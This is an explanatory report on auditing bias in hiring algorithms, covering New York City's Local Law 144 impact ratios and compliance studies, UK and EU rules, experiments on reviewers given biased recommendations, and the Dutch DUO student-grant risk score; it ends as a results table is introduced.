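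The law covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decisions. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) defines that phrase by how staff use the tool's score, ranking or recommendation. The law applies if they:

- rely on it alone;
- give it more weight than any other criterion; or
- use it to overrule conclusions they drew from other factors, including human judgement.

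Suppose two employers license the same résumé scorer. One needs an audit because it gives the score 40% of the weight, more than the interview or the skills test at 30% each. The other gives the score 30% and the interview and test 35% each, so it doesn't need an audit, even though the tool may be equally biased at both. The score's actual influence may also differ from its official weight, since a recruiter who sees a low score before an interview may judge the interview more harshly. Measuring that influence would require evidence about the recruiter's behaviour, such as an experiment.

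Two further definitions narrow the law. It covers a tool only if a computer chose at least some of the tool's inputs and their weights, so a formula written by hand is exempt, however biased it is. The law also defines a candidate as someone who has applied for a specific position, so a recruiter who searches a CV database for people to approach, as recruiters at the Danish portal Jobindex do, needs no audit. This gap is large because algorithms have historically been most prominent in sourcing, the stage at which employers build a pool of candidates, according to *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Fabris, Baranowska and colleagues, 2025).

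### How auditors calculate the impact ratio

If a tool selects or classifies people, the auditor calculates the usual impact ratio, with the most selected group as the reference. If it gives scores, the auditor first finds the median score of all applicants. A group's "scoring rate" is the share of its members who score above that median, and its impact ratio is that rate divided by the highest group's scoring rate. The auditor calculates these ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined, which gives up to 23 ratios per tool.

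The department illustrates the second method with a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit". In its example, 54.3% of men and 44.7% of women score above the median, a ratio of 0.82. But only 25% of Asian women do, compared with 75% of Hispanic men, a ratio of 0.33. An employer with these results could publish them and keep using the tool, because Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, though other laws against discrimination would still apply.

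The median is an odd place to measure, because few employers interview half of their applicants. An invented example with 1,000 applicants in each of two groups shows what can go wrong:

| Cut-off | Group A above it | Group B above it | Impact ratio (B ÷ A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median score, as in the audit | 520 | 480 | 0.92 |
| Top 10%, whom the employer interviews | 130 | 70 | 0.54 |

Both rows describe the same scores. The employer would publish 0.92, although a member of group B is little more than half as likely as a member of group A to get an interview.

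The figures required for scoring tools therefore don't measure what staff do, but the position is less clear for tools that select people. In the rule's example, 100 Hispanic women apply and 40 are "selected for an interview after use of" the tool. If a recruiter made the final choice of those 40, the ratio reflects her decisions as well as the tool's. Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the rules leave open whether the auditor should examine the tool alone, the entire decision process or some part of it. Galdón-Clavell is right that the law does not require anyone to assess the wider hiring process, but some published ratios may include human decisions anyway, without showing how much of a gap came from staff.

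### Pooled data and published results

Auditors must normally use historical data, meaning records from real use of the tool, which can come from several employers. An employer can rely on other employers' records if it has given the auditor its own or has never used the tool before. The rule sets no minimum share for the employer's own records, so the audit on its website may cover hardly any of its applicants. If there are too few records for a statistically significant audit, the auditor may use test data instead but must explain how that data was produced.

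Employers choose different cut-offs and attract different applicants, so the same tool can have different effects at each one. A ratio pooled across employers can therefore look acceptable even when one employer's own ratio is well below the four-fifths benchmark. Pooling makes sense if the tool has much the same effect everywhere.

Employers must publish:

- the date of the audit and the date they began using the tool;
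- the source of the data and an explanation of them;
- the number of applicants, the selection or scoring rate and the impact ratio for each group;
- the number of people whose sex or race the auditor did not know.

Auditors may leave out the ratio for a group that makes up less than 2% of the data. Employers do not have to publish the cut-off they use, the weight they give the score or how often staff depart from it, so a candidate cannot tell from the summary whether it describes the process she is about to enter.

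### How many employers complied

A few months after enforcement began, Wright and colleagues asked 155 Cornell University students to look for audits as a job seeker would (*Null Compliance*, 2024). Each student spent up to 30 minutes per employer searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed profiles. Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit report and 13 a notice to candidates. Among the 267 advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted a report and 12 a notice.

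The 5% who posted a report are a share of all 391 employers in the sample. Galdón-Clavell describes them as 5% of covered employers, but nobody knows how many of the 391 the law covered. An employer for which the students found no report might use no such tool, have decided that its tool was exempt, have posted a report that the students missed, or be breaking the law. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders cannot tell whether a missing report is a violation. They contacted the employers, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them. The sample consisted mainly of companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it is weak evidence about employers of, for instance, warehouse staff.

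Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports were below 0.8. Wright and colleagues suspect that employers withheld reports with worse results. One employer had removed a report containing ratios below 0.8 before the study began, and several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Withholding a report could be rational, since the researchers put the maximum fine at $547,500 a year, while a low published ratio could help someone bring a much costlier discrimination case.

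Those auditors were among the 16 experts and practitioners whom Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed for *Auditing Work*. Most liked the law's purpose but thought the law worked poorly, particularly because employers could decide for themselves whether it covered them. The researchers also read the 46 public comments on the last draft of the rule. Civil society groups had often asked the city to drop the phrase "substantially assist" because it would let employers exempt themselves. The city kept the phrase, as industry groups wanted.

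The interviews also give reason to doubt some of the numbers. Employers must obtain the audit, but vendors often hold the data, and auditors had to press them for it. One auditor said that someone acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". The rules forbid auditors from guessing applicants' race or sex, yet interviewees said that some auditors inferred them from names. One client had no data on gender and assumed an even split. These accounts show that such problems can occur, but they come from a small group, some of whom sell services under the law, and can't establish how common the problems are.

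### What 116 published audits contain

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports. About 75% of the reports used historical data, 16% used test data, and the rest did not make clear which. Some of the test data could not have shown how a tool affected applicants. In one case, the auditor had produced the scores with a random number generator.

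Because audits could pool data from several employers, a reader usually could not tell how much of an employer's own data had gone into its audit. Audits of tools from the vendor HireVue, posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington, contained some identical results, probably because they drew on the same calculations.

In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This is a share of audits, while the nine low ratios out of 386 are a share of individual ratios, so the two findings don't conflict. An audit with 23 ratios counts towards the 53% even if only one of them is low. The second study also covers more audits over a longer period.

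The 53% figure also doesn't mean that half of the tools are biased. With many small groups, one will often trail the best-placed group by chance. An auditor whom Groves and colleagues interviewed similarly complained that, under the law, the reference group is chosen after the results are known, which undermines the usual statistical tests. The low ratios in the 116 audits are partly consistent with chance. None came from comparing women with men. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, a non-white group fell below four-fifths of the white rate, and the other 59% showed no clear pattern.

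Missing data are a bigger problem. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had not given their race or sex. To see how much this could matter, Gerchick and colleagues worked out the highest and lowest selection rates a group could have. If *n* members of a group applied, *k* of them got through, and *x* applicants are of unknown group, the true rate lies between

*k* ÷ (*n* + *x*) and (*k* + *x*) ÷ (*n* + *x*).

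The lower limit assumes that all the unknown applicants belong to the group and were rejected, and the upper limit assumes that they all belong to it and were selected. In the department's example of a selection tool, which has 250 unknown applicants, the reported ratio for women is 0.98, but it could be anywhere from 0.81 to 1.17. For the 119 Native Hawaiians and Pacific Islanders, the reported ratio is 0.85 and the range is 0.27 to 1.58.

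This method puts the lower limit below 0.8 for 70% of the ratios in the published audits. The researchers accept that the applicants whose group is unknown are unlikely to all come from one group. If they have the same mix of groups as the other applicants, the figure falls to 28%. Even then, a published ratio just above the 0.8 benchmark is weak evidence that a tool passes it.

### Enforcement and changes in 2026

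In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies in the state, reported on the city's enforcement of the law between July 2023 and June 2025. The Comptroller called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). According to a company blog post, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, the department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17. The department had received only two complaints in two years, according to the same post.

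The shortage of complaints is unsurprising. According to the Comptroller's announcement, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department struggled to spot violations when an employer neither disclosed its use of AI nor posted an audit. Applicants who don't know that a tool rejected them also have no reason to complain about a missing audit, so employers that conceal their use of AI are the hardest to catch.

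The department has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DCI and DLA Piper both expect stricter enforcement, but both have clients who would pay for help complying, and DCI conducts the law's bias audits for employers. The law itself appears unchanged. In August 2026, the city's page on it, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, still listed only the 2021 law and the existing rule.

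Since January 2026, the Illinois Human Rights Act has required employers to give notice when they use AI in employment decisions and has banned discriminatory uses (Cunningham and Witt, 2026). The ban applies to how an employer uses a tool, whereas a New York employer can satisfy Local Law 144 even if the result it publishes is bad.

### The UK's test of human involvement

UK data protection law does not require employers to publish impact ratios. A central question is whether a person was meaningfully involved in each decision. If nobody was, the employer must provide safeguards, including a way for the candidate to contest the decision. In 2026 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces the law, reviewed how employers were using automated recruitment. The review drew on evidence from employers, research on public attitudes, and roundtables with participants including civil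 society groups and trade unions.

The ICO's *Fairness, bias and discrimination* reports that the findings on human involvement, transparency and safeguards all indicated a lack of fairness. One employer assessed candidates with a chat-based tool that rated them green, amber or red. Staff were formally free to decide whom to interview, whether a candidate was rated green or red. But the ICO found no evidence that the employer regularly checked the tool's decisions for accuracy or bias. The employer also did not track how often reviewers offered jobs to candidates rated red.

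New York employers don't have to record how often reviewers hire applicants with a red rating, although this rate is part of how staff affect hiring outcomes. If reviewers almost never hire these applicants, their freedom to do so may make little difference. To check for bias, an employer would also have to calculate the rate for each group.

The ICO also found good practice. Many employers said they had asked vendors about bias testing, run their own trials or kept monitoring their tools, in some cases through monthly bias reviews. Some hid irrelevant information about candidates from hiring managers. Most of the tools ended with an optional question about demographic details. Employers used the answers to monitor bias, not to choose candidates. If enough people answer, this question supplies the demographic data that many New York audits lack.

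These findings are less precise than New York's ratios. The ICO's account of fairness refers to "many" and "some" employers and relies partly on what they chose to report. The ICO did not fully explore how accurate the tools were. It examined whether employers had procedures for catching unfair decisions, but did not compare how reviewers treated different groups. "Meaningful" has no numerical definition, so the regulator has to look closely at each employer before deciding whether a review is genuine.

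### What the EU will require

The EU's AI Act classes hiring systems as high-risk. It divides the duties between vendors, which it calls providers, and deployers:

| Subject | Vendor | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Risk and data | Manage risks throughout the tool's life; examine training and test data for possible bias | Make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative |
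| Human oversight | Design the tool so that people can understand its limits, guard against automation bias and override it | Assign people with the necessary competence, training and authority |
| Monitoring | Collect and analyse data on how the tool performs after sale | Follow the instructions, monitor the tool and report risks; keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
| Information | Give deployers instructions, including the tool's known limitations | Tell workers before using the tool at work; tell candidates when it helps to make decisions about them |

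Some deployers must also assess the effect on people's fundamental rights before they first use a tool. They describe the process in which they will use it, the people it may affect, the risks to them, the human oversight and what they will do if something goes wrong. This is the closest of these rules to an end-to-end evaluation, but deployers predict the effects rather than measure them. In hiring, the requirement applies to public bodies and to private organisations that provide public services. Barcelona's employment agency would probably have to do an assessment, but other private companies would not, even if they used the same tool to fill the same vacancy.

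The duties on oversight and logging address weaknesses that New York's law does not cover. Yet a deployer could train its reviewers, give them authority to override the tool and keep every log without comparing the reviewers' decisions across groups. A search tool's logs might have preserved the search terms that were missing in Barcelona, but would not have recorded why an analyst left someone off a shortlist.

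The EU duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but Galdón-Clavell notes that EU lawmakers agreed in May 2026 to postpone them to 2 December 2027. Until then there will be no evidence of how well they work, so any comparison with New York will be between a law already in use and duties that have not yet started.

### The case for a narrow test

New York's approach has practical advantages. An auditor needs only applicant counts and simple division, and can apply the same formulas to every tool. The department says its calculations are consistent with federal guidelines that employers already knew. UK and EU regulators, by contrast, will have to decide what counts as meaningful involvement or sufficient competence, and employers can dispute both.

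Cen and Alur add that people are harder to test than software. An auditor can query a tool thousands of times, even before anyone uses it, and get the answers it would give in practice. To check a company's staff for discrimination in the same way, the auditor would have to gather everyone involved in hiring, give them a set of applications and watch them decide. That would be slow and expensive, and the staff could behave better than usual. The comparison is a little unfair to end-to-end evaluation, because evaluators can also study records of past staff decisions, as the researchers at Jobindex did. New York also gets only part of the benefit of being able to query a tool, because its audits mostly rely on past records rather than queries the auditor designs.

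One defence of the law is that it is a first step. One of the people Groves and colleagues interviewed compared it to a "first pancake", which always comes out badly but makes the later ones better. The city had limited power over vendors based elsewhere, so it regulated the employers within its reach. Some auditors said that the law had prompted clients to document their tools and discuss them internally. Lam and colleagues, who have tested hiring tools themselves, built the broader approach in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) partly around the law. They argue that mathematical tests alone cannot prevent discrimination.

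The Columbia News Service reported in *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) that some employers stopped using the tools because of the law. Whether this helped applicants depends on how the employers chose people instead, and nobody has to publish selection rates for decisions made without a tool. Wright and colleagues would require employers to report on the alternative to the tool as well, so that candidates could compare the two.

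The enforcement record weakens the claim that a computable test is easy to enforce. The department's difficulty was finding out which employers needed an audit, not doing the arithmetic. Whether an employer needed one depended on how its staff weighed a score, which the department could not see from a website. New York thus made coverage depend on how people use the score, which is hard to check, but left that use out of the audit, where measuring it would have been useful.

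The researchers' proposals would reverse some of this. Wright and colleagues want the law to cover any system that turns applicants' data into a simple score or ranking, however the employer describes its use. Gerchick and colleagues want employers to file audits in a public register before using a tool, and auditors to measure disparities across the whole range of scores, taking account of the employer's actual cut-offs. Both changes would keep the test narrow and computable. Employers could also publish two selection rates for each group, one based on the tool's recommendations and one after staff have reviewed them. An employer that already records both could use the same formula, and comparing the two resulting ratios would show whether its staff had narrowed or widened the gap between groups.

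## Experiments with reviewers who see biased hiring recommendations

Regulators in the UK and the EU want a person to be able to correct a hiring tool's mistakes. Hiring records rarely show whether reviewers do so, because nobody knows what the same reviewer would have decided without the tool. Researchers can test this by setting the bias of the recommendations themselves and comparing decisions made with and without them. The results vary a great deal. In one experiment people reproduced most of a tool's bias, and in another they rejected much of its advice but still changed whom they favoured.

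### Screening résumés with simulated advice

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 people in the US to screen candidates for 16 occupations. Eight were well paid, such as nurse practitioner and construction manager, and eight were poorly paid, such as housekeeper and usher. For each vacancy, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and pick three people to interview. Two of the candidates were White and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the participant's group. The fifth had experience in a different occupation and served as an attention check.

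The other four were about equally qualified. The researchers generated work histories with ChatGPT and had 40 other people rate them. For each occupation, they kept the four with the most similar ratings. They signalled race through names and membership of student and ethnic associations. All the candidates had men's names.

Each participant screened four vacancies, the first without advice. The other three came in random order, with neutral, moderately biased and severely biased recommendations. Neutral advice recommended one White and one non-White candidate. Severely biased advice recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other. To set the moderate bias, the researchers measured how three language models ranked résumés, but no model ran during the experiment. White candidates received 61% to 84% of the recommendations, depending on the type of job and the comparison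 group. Other participants saw the same bias reversed.

The table shows how likely participants were to choose two White candidates and one non-White candidate, rather than the reverse:

| Advice | Well-paid jobs | Poorly paid jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Neutral | 49% | 54% |
| Moderately favours White candidates | 75% | 70% |
| Severely favours White candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Moderately favours non-White candidates | 25% | 23% |
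| Severely favours non-White candidates | 9% | 14% |

These figures come from 1,526 completed screenings. The researchers had dropped 345 in which the participant chose the unqualified candidate, and another 429 because of an error in the recommendations. Of the 16 comparisons between biased advice and either no advice or neutral advice, 13 were statistically significant.

The 90% is the share of decisions in which most of the chosen candidates came from the favoured group, not the share of favoured candidates who got an interview. Participants had to take three of the four qualified candidates, so even someone who always followed the tool's recommendations would have picked half of the disfavoured group. If *p* is the chance of a White majority, the selection rate is (1 + *p*) ÷ 2 for White candidates and (2 − *p*) ÷ 2 for the others. At *p* = 0.904, these rates are 95% and 55%, which gives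 an impact ratio of 0.58, close to the design's minimum of 0.50. With moderate bias towards White candidates in well-paid jobs, the ratio is 0.71, which is also below the four-fifths benchmark. Without advice, the ratio is 1.01.

Wilson and colleagues conclude that people chose equally between the groups when they had no advice or neutral advice. This is convincing for well-paid jobs. For poorly paid jobs, the difference between 41% and 54% is not statistically significant but may still be real. The screening without advice always came first, so practice or tiredness could have affected the comparison with later screenings. The comparison with neutral advice avoids that problem and shows much the same effect.

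### Bias training and opinions of the advice

Half of the participants took an implicit association test before screening résumés, and the rest took it afterwards. The test measures how quickly someone sorts words and pictures into categories. Here, people would count as associating White people with high status if they sorted faster when White people shared a category with high-status words than when another group did. Some employers use such tests in training on unconscious bias.

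Participants who took the test before screening candidates made less stereotypical choices than those who screened first. For well-paid jobs, their preference for Black candidates was 13.0% higher and for Hispanic candidates 12.7% higher. When the choice was between White and Asian candidates, the difference appeared in poorly paid jobs instead, where their preference for Asian candidates was 12.6% lower. The overall interaction between task order and job type was significant, but none of the individual comparisons was.

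HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* overstates this result by calling it a 13% drop in bias. The 13% is a change in participants' choices averaged over every kind of advice, including no advice. Wilson and colleagues found no significant change in how people responded to biased advice in particular when they took the test first. Participants' test scores did not help predict their choices either. The test may simply have reminded people of racial stereotypes or let them guess what the experiment was about.

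After the screening, participants rated the quality of the advice and its importance to their decisions. Those who thought it was good or important tended to follow it more, but it sometimes influenced even those with a low opinion of it. When severely biased advice favoured non-White candidates for well-paid jobs, people who rated the advice poor were still 44.6% less likely to prefer White candidates than they were without advice.

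People who said the advice was unimportant changed their decisions by only 4% on average when severe bias matched a racial stereotype, but by 49.3% when it contradicted the stereotype. Wilson and colleagues suggest that familiar biases are easier to notice. This part of the analysis was exploratory, and people rated the advice afterwards, so agreeing with it may have improved their opinion of it.

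### Why separate tests of the tool and the reviewers are not enough

Suppose an employer tests the tool alone and finds that it always favours White candidates. It then tests its reviewers without the tool and finds no preference. Neither test reveals how much influence the advice will have. If reviewers follow it in a share *f* of cases and otherwise choose as they would have done alone, the chance that the final choice favours White candidates is

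*f* × (the tool's rate) + (1 − *f*) × (the reviewers' own rate).

For well-paid jobs in Wilson and colleagues' experiment, the tool's rate under severe bias was 1, the reviewers' own rate was 0.493 and the resulting rate was 0.904. So *f*, the weight of the tool's advice in the result, was about 0.81. If *f* had been 0.10, the same tool and reviewers would have produced a rate of 0.54. An employer can learn *f* only by observing reviewers who can see the tool's advice.

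Tests of the tool alone can be very large. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested 14 language models for racial bias, giving each one 24,024 pairs of résumés, one from a Black candidate and one from a White candidate, and measuring how much more often the model's answer was yes for the White candidate. Such tests can keep the tool's rate up to date as vendors change models, but they cannot supply *f*.

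Even *f* may be too simple, because people do not follow all recommendations equally. In *Investigations of Performance and Bias in Human-AI Teamwork in Hiring*, Peng, Nushi and colleagues (2022) showed crowdworkers eight short biographies and asked them to find the four people in a given occupation, such as surgeon. The other four worked in an easily confused occupation, such as physician. Each set had equal numbers of women and men in both occupations.

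Some participants worked alone, and others saw recommendations from one of three models: a deep neural network, a simpler "bag of words" model that relies on which words appear in a text, or a model that chose at random. The screen looked the same in each case, and nobody saw an explanation. The table shows the rate at which women were correctly identified minus the rate for men, in percentage points. A minus sign means that men were correctly identified more often, and † marks a statistically significant gap.

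| Occupation | People alone | Network alone | People with network | Word model alone | People with word model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paralegal | +9† | +11† | +3 | +23† | +15† |
| Physician | −2 | +9† | 0 | +5 | +6 |
| Surgeon | −6 | −7† | −3 | −16† | −16† |
| Teacher | +10† | +3 | +2 | +4 | +7 |

The other two occupations, attorney and professor, had no significant gaps. The paralegal results don't fit the formula above. People alone favoured women by 9 points and the network by 11, but together they favoured women by only 3, and no value of *f* between 0 and 1 gives that result. Chance could explain the mismatch, because each gap is based on about 400 women and 400 men, which gives a margin of error of roughly seven points either way.

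Peng and colleagues conclude that an unbiased network reduced people's bias while the word model induced it. But three of the network's gaps are significant in their own table, so the network was not unbiased. The results with random recommendations also raise doubts about the pattern, because the gap for teachers fell from 10 points to 3 while the gap for surgeons grew from 6 points in men's favour to 13.

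The evidence about wrong recommendations is stronger. Depending on the occupation, participants accepted 70–81% of the word model's mistakes but 50–66% of the network's, which was close to the rate for random advice. Participants were also most accurate with the word model, correctly identifying 66–75% of the relevant candidates, compared with 61–70% with the network and 52–61% alone. An employer who chose the tool that most improved reviewers' accuracy would therefore have chosen the one whose mistakes reviewers were most likely to accept.

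Peng and colleagues suggest that people found the word model's choices easier to understand. This is plausible but untested, since participants saw only the recommendations. The two models agreed about equally often with the choices people made alone, so greater similarity to the reviewers' own judgments does not seem to explain the difference.

### Professionals with money at stake

The participants in these two experiments were mainly members of the public. In Wilson and colleagues' study, the largest group (39.2%) reported a small amount of hiring experience. Participants received $8.65 whatever they decided, no employer would have to work with the people they picked, and nobody lost a job. Because the candidates were equally qualified, participants had little else to help them choose among four people in four minutes, so using the tool to break a tie was reasonable if they did not know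 it was biased. A recruiter with a clear favourite has more reason to override it.

Caliskan, the study's senior author, told HCAMag that getting access to real hiring data is "almost impossible". Jobindex's logs are an exception, but the difficulty of getting such data is still a good reason to run a laboratory study.

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with more realistic reviewers and consequences. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran it with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The applicants were 528 members of the public. Some professionals "hired" applicants and earned more if the person they hired had done more sums in a five-minute task. Others "lent" money to applicants and earned whatever one of them had chosen to repay. Applicants received money only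 if a professional chose them.

Each professional chose between two applicants 12 times, based on each applicant's gender, age, nationality, education, income and a score for motivation and self-confidence. About a third had no tool. Another third saw grades from a "fair" tool that did not use gender or nationality. The rest saw grades from a "generic" tool that used both and favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told this group that relying on the tool could lead them to discriminate.

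The professionals followed neither tool closely. Even when a tool graded one applicant two levels above the other, they chose the higher-graded applicant only about 55% of the time. If they would otherwise have chosen that applicant half of the time, *f* was about 0.10, compared with 0.81 for Wilson and colleagues' participants. The professionals were also no more likely to follow the fair tool than the one they had been warned about.

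Ignoring the advice cost the professionals money. Applicants hired with help from the generic tool had done an average of 59.9 sums, compared with 59.1 for those hired without a tool. If the professionals had followed every recommendation, the average would have been 64.8. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues interpret this as algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even when it would improve the decision. They did not see the automation bias that lawmakers worry about. The EU Policy Lab (2024), the unit of the Joint Research Centre that led the project, reported that human overseers "largely ignored AI advice".

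But the advice still affected who was chosen. Without a tool, the professionals favoured women, and the fair tool removed that preference. The conference paper reports that the generic tool turned the preference into discrimination against women. The longer report's summary also describes a new bias against women, but its main analysis describes only a smaller disadvantage for men, with a reversal among male professionals. The generic tool also reduced Italian applicants' chances, while the fair tool barely changed preferences about nationality. The professionals' initial preferences were probably small enough for a weak influence to cancel or reverse them.

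The researchers also tested whether a fair and accurate tool could help a prejudiced reviewer to discriminate. Suppose a woman would score 7 at a job and a man 6, and the reviewer hires the man unless the woman seems at least 2 points better. With an accurate tool, the reviewer sees a difference of 1 and hires the man. Without it, the reviewer might misjudge the scores as 8 and 5 and hire the woman. Gaudeul and colleagues found no sign of this effect, but the fair tool did not stop people from acting on their own preferences either. The professionals' stated preferences influenced their choices about equally with a fair tool, a generic tool or none.

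The professionals rated the generic tool as no less fair than the fair one, despite the warning. Those who said they had relied on a tool were not significantly more likely to have followed its recommendations. An employer that surveys its reviewers to check for automation bias could therefore get uninformative answers.

### What employers want from reviewers

After the experiment, the researchers interviewed 13 of the professionals. Some said they would accept a discriminatory recommendation if it fitted their company's strategy. "A bank is there to make money, not to help people," said one who worked in banking. They generally saw their role as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. Most did not know whether their company had an organised way to prevent discrimination, although 71% of all the professionals in the experiment said their company had a diversity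 policy.

Thirteen volunteers cannot show how common these attitudes are. But the interviews suggest that a reviewer who ignores a tool when working alone might follow it at work if managers favour the same candidates, or if overriding it means having to justify the decision. The experiment could not measure this because it had no employer giving instructions.

Bursell and Roumbanis (2024), in *After the algorithms*, studied one of Sweden's largest food retailers as it moved from traditional to algorithmic recruitment. According to Nordic Labour Journal's *AI in recruitment*, the company already had a diverse workforce and wanted to improve its mix of staff. Using employment records and job applications, the researchers found that algorithmic recruitment reduced diversity instead. They attribute this mainly to how recruiting managers and the algorithms interacted, rather than to biased algorithms.

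If they are right, testing the algorithm alone would have missed the main cause. The setting is much more realistic than an online experiment, but the evidence about causes is weaker. The researchers compared two ways of recruiting during a transition without randomly assigning managers to them, so other changes at the company could have contributed.

Experiments in real hiring can address that weakness, but they do not always measure bias. In the two hiring experiments in *Better Together* (2025), finalists chosen with information from an AI interview passed the final interview about 20 percentage points more often than finalists chosen from résumés. But an overall pass rate does not show whether every group had an equal chance of becoming a finalist.

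### When reviewers pass on, weaken or enlarge a bias

These studies differ in too many ways to isolate a single cause, but one condition that seems to matter is how much the reviewer can consider besides the tool's recommendation. Wilson and colleagues' participants had little time and few reasons to prefer one qualified candidate over another, and they passed on most of the tool's bias. The Joint Research Centre's professionals first stated which characteristics they preferred, then compared applicants who differed in several ways, and they followed the advice much less. Recruiters at Jobindex, who could search beyond the tool's list, also reduced its disparity.

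Having other information does not guarantee a fairer result, because reviewers may use it to act on their own preferences. If those preferences oppose the tool's bias, the two can partly cancel out, as happened when professionals who favoured women used a tool biased towards men. If they match the tool's bias, the overall bias may grow. The conference paper concludes that professionals followed the generic tool more often when its bias matched their preferences. The results by gender support this, since the tool had more influence on men. The longer report contradicts itself on nationality, describing the tool's bias towards Germans as more influential among Italians in one passage and among Germans in another.

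The kind of mistake a tool makes also matters. Peng and colleagues' participants accepted far more of one model's errors than another's, although both appeared on the same screen with no explanation. If reviewers tend to spot a tool's mistakes about men and miss its mistakes about women, their corrections will widen the gap between men and women even if they improve overall accuracy.

Employers control some of these conditions. The professionals who spoke to Gaudeul and colleagues wanted clearer guidance on when to override a tool, and feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well. The experiment provided neither, so it cannot show whether either would have made decisions fairer.

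## Dutch student grant checks: how manual selection enlarged a biased risk score

Reviewers in the hiring experiments sometimes weakened a tool's bias, but staff at DUO, the Dutch government agency that pays student grants, made a risk score's bias much larger. From 2012 to 2023, DUO used the score to help decide which students to check for misuse of the grant for living away from home. In 2014, students with a non-European migration background got a high-risk label twice as often as students of Dutch origin, and staff then selected them for a check about six times as often.

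These figures come from *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) by Algorithm Audit, a foundation that tests algorithms for bias. DUO commissioned the work. The auditors compared groups at each step, from the score to the appeal. They included all 248,650 students who held the grant on 1 February 2014, so the results have no sampling error.

### How DUO chose whom to visit

Students could get the grant only if they lived away from their parents, and some registered at another address while still living at home. DUO built the score to find them, so it was both vendor and deployer. An earlier report on the same checks, Algorithm Audit's *Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024), sets out the formula:

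risk score = education factor × (points for age and distance + adjustment).

The education factor was 1.2 for the lowest vocational courses, 1.1 for other vocational courses, 1.0 for higher professional education and 0.8 for university. Students aged 25 or over who lived more than 50 km from their parents got the fewest points for age and distance, 5, and students aged 15 to 18 who lived in the same postcode as their parents got the most, 120. The adjustment added at most 30 points, depending on the student's age when they left home and when they moved to their current address.

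A 21-year-old living 4 km from her parents, for example, got 65 points for age and distance. With no adjustment, her score was 78 (high risk) if she took one of the lowest vocational courses and 52 (medium risk) if she went to university. DUO divided the scores into very high risk (80–180), high (60–79), medium (40–59), low (20–39), very low (1–19) and unknown (0). It gave students a 0 if it did not know how far they lived from their parents.

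Staff then worked through a list of students for each region. They left out anyone whom the rules exempted from visits, including students in student houses, couples, single parents and people staying with the Salvation Army. They took the rest roughly in order, from the highest score down, but could move a student up because of an unusual living situation. Their written instructions told them to look in the top three risk categories for students who, for example:

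- had registered close to their parents;
- had registered with a family with small children, or with elderly people who were not relatives;
- had registered at an address that was not a home, or had less than 12 square metres of floor space per resident;
- lived more than an hour and a half from their course and had no internship to explain it.

Contractors visited the selected students, and the number of visits in each region depended on DUO's agreements with the contractors. DUO then decided whether a student had misused the grant. If it found misuse, it could reclaim the money and fine the student, who could appeal.

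### The proxies in the score

Two of the score's criteria, education and distance from their parents, were proxies for students' origin, which the score did not use. A proxy is an apparently neutral characteristic that correlates strongly with a protected one. In 2014, 22.0% of grant holders had a non-European migration background, meaning that they or at least one parent had been born outside Europe. The share was 63.3% among students on the lowest vocational courses and 13.2% among those at university. It was about 42% among students who lived within a kilometre of their parents but in a different postcode, and 11.1% among those who lived more than 50 km away.

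Age had the opposite effect. Students with a non-European migration background tended to be older, and older students got fewer points. This offset only part of the effect of education and distance.

A proxy can still be a good predictor, but there is little evidence that these criteria helped DUO find misuse. Officials and investigators had chosen the criteria by 2010, relying on experience, "common sense" and patterns they noticed in lists of students. DUO set the weights using data on 934 students, but nobody recorded how it had picked those students. If they came from earlier targeted checks, groups that officials already suspected could have ended up with higher weights.

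Two random samples provide a better test, because DUO checked the students in them regardless of their scores:

| Random sample | Misuse among high-risk students | Misuse among all others |
|---|---|---|
| 2014, all types of education | 7 of 49 (14.3%) | 7 of 338 (2.1%) |
| 2017, vocational students only | 2 of 111 (1.8%) | 9 of 182 (4.9%) |

Here "high-risk" covers the top two categories. The difference in 2014 is statistically significant, so the score could separate high from low risk in a mixed population. The 2017 sample, which is small, provides no evidence that it could do so among vocational students, the only new students who could get the grant from 2015 to 2023. DUO considered changing the score when the rules changed in 2015 but kept it as it was.

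### Following students from the score to the check

The earlier report could not compare students by origin, because DUO had no data on it. The consultancy PwC, working for the education ministry, tried using postcode averages, but could not say with full certainty whether DUO had treated similar cases the same way. Algorithm Audit had rejected that method because the students in a neighbourhood may differ from its other residents. In May 2024 the national statistics office, Statistics Netherlands, combined DUO's records with its own data on country of birth. It gave the auditors group totals, rounded to the nearest ten, so they did not need to know any individual's origin.

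The table gives impact ratios for students with a non-European migration background relative to students of Dutch origin. Here, ratios above 1 indicate disadvantage.

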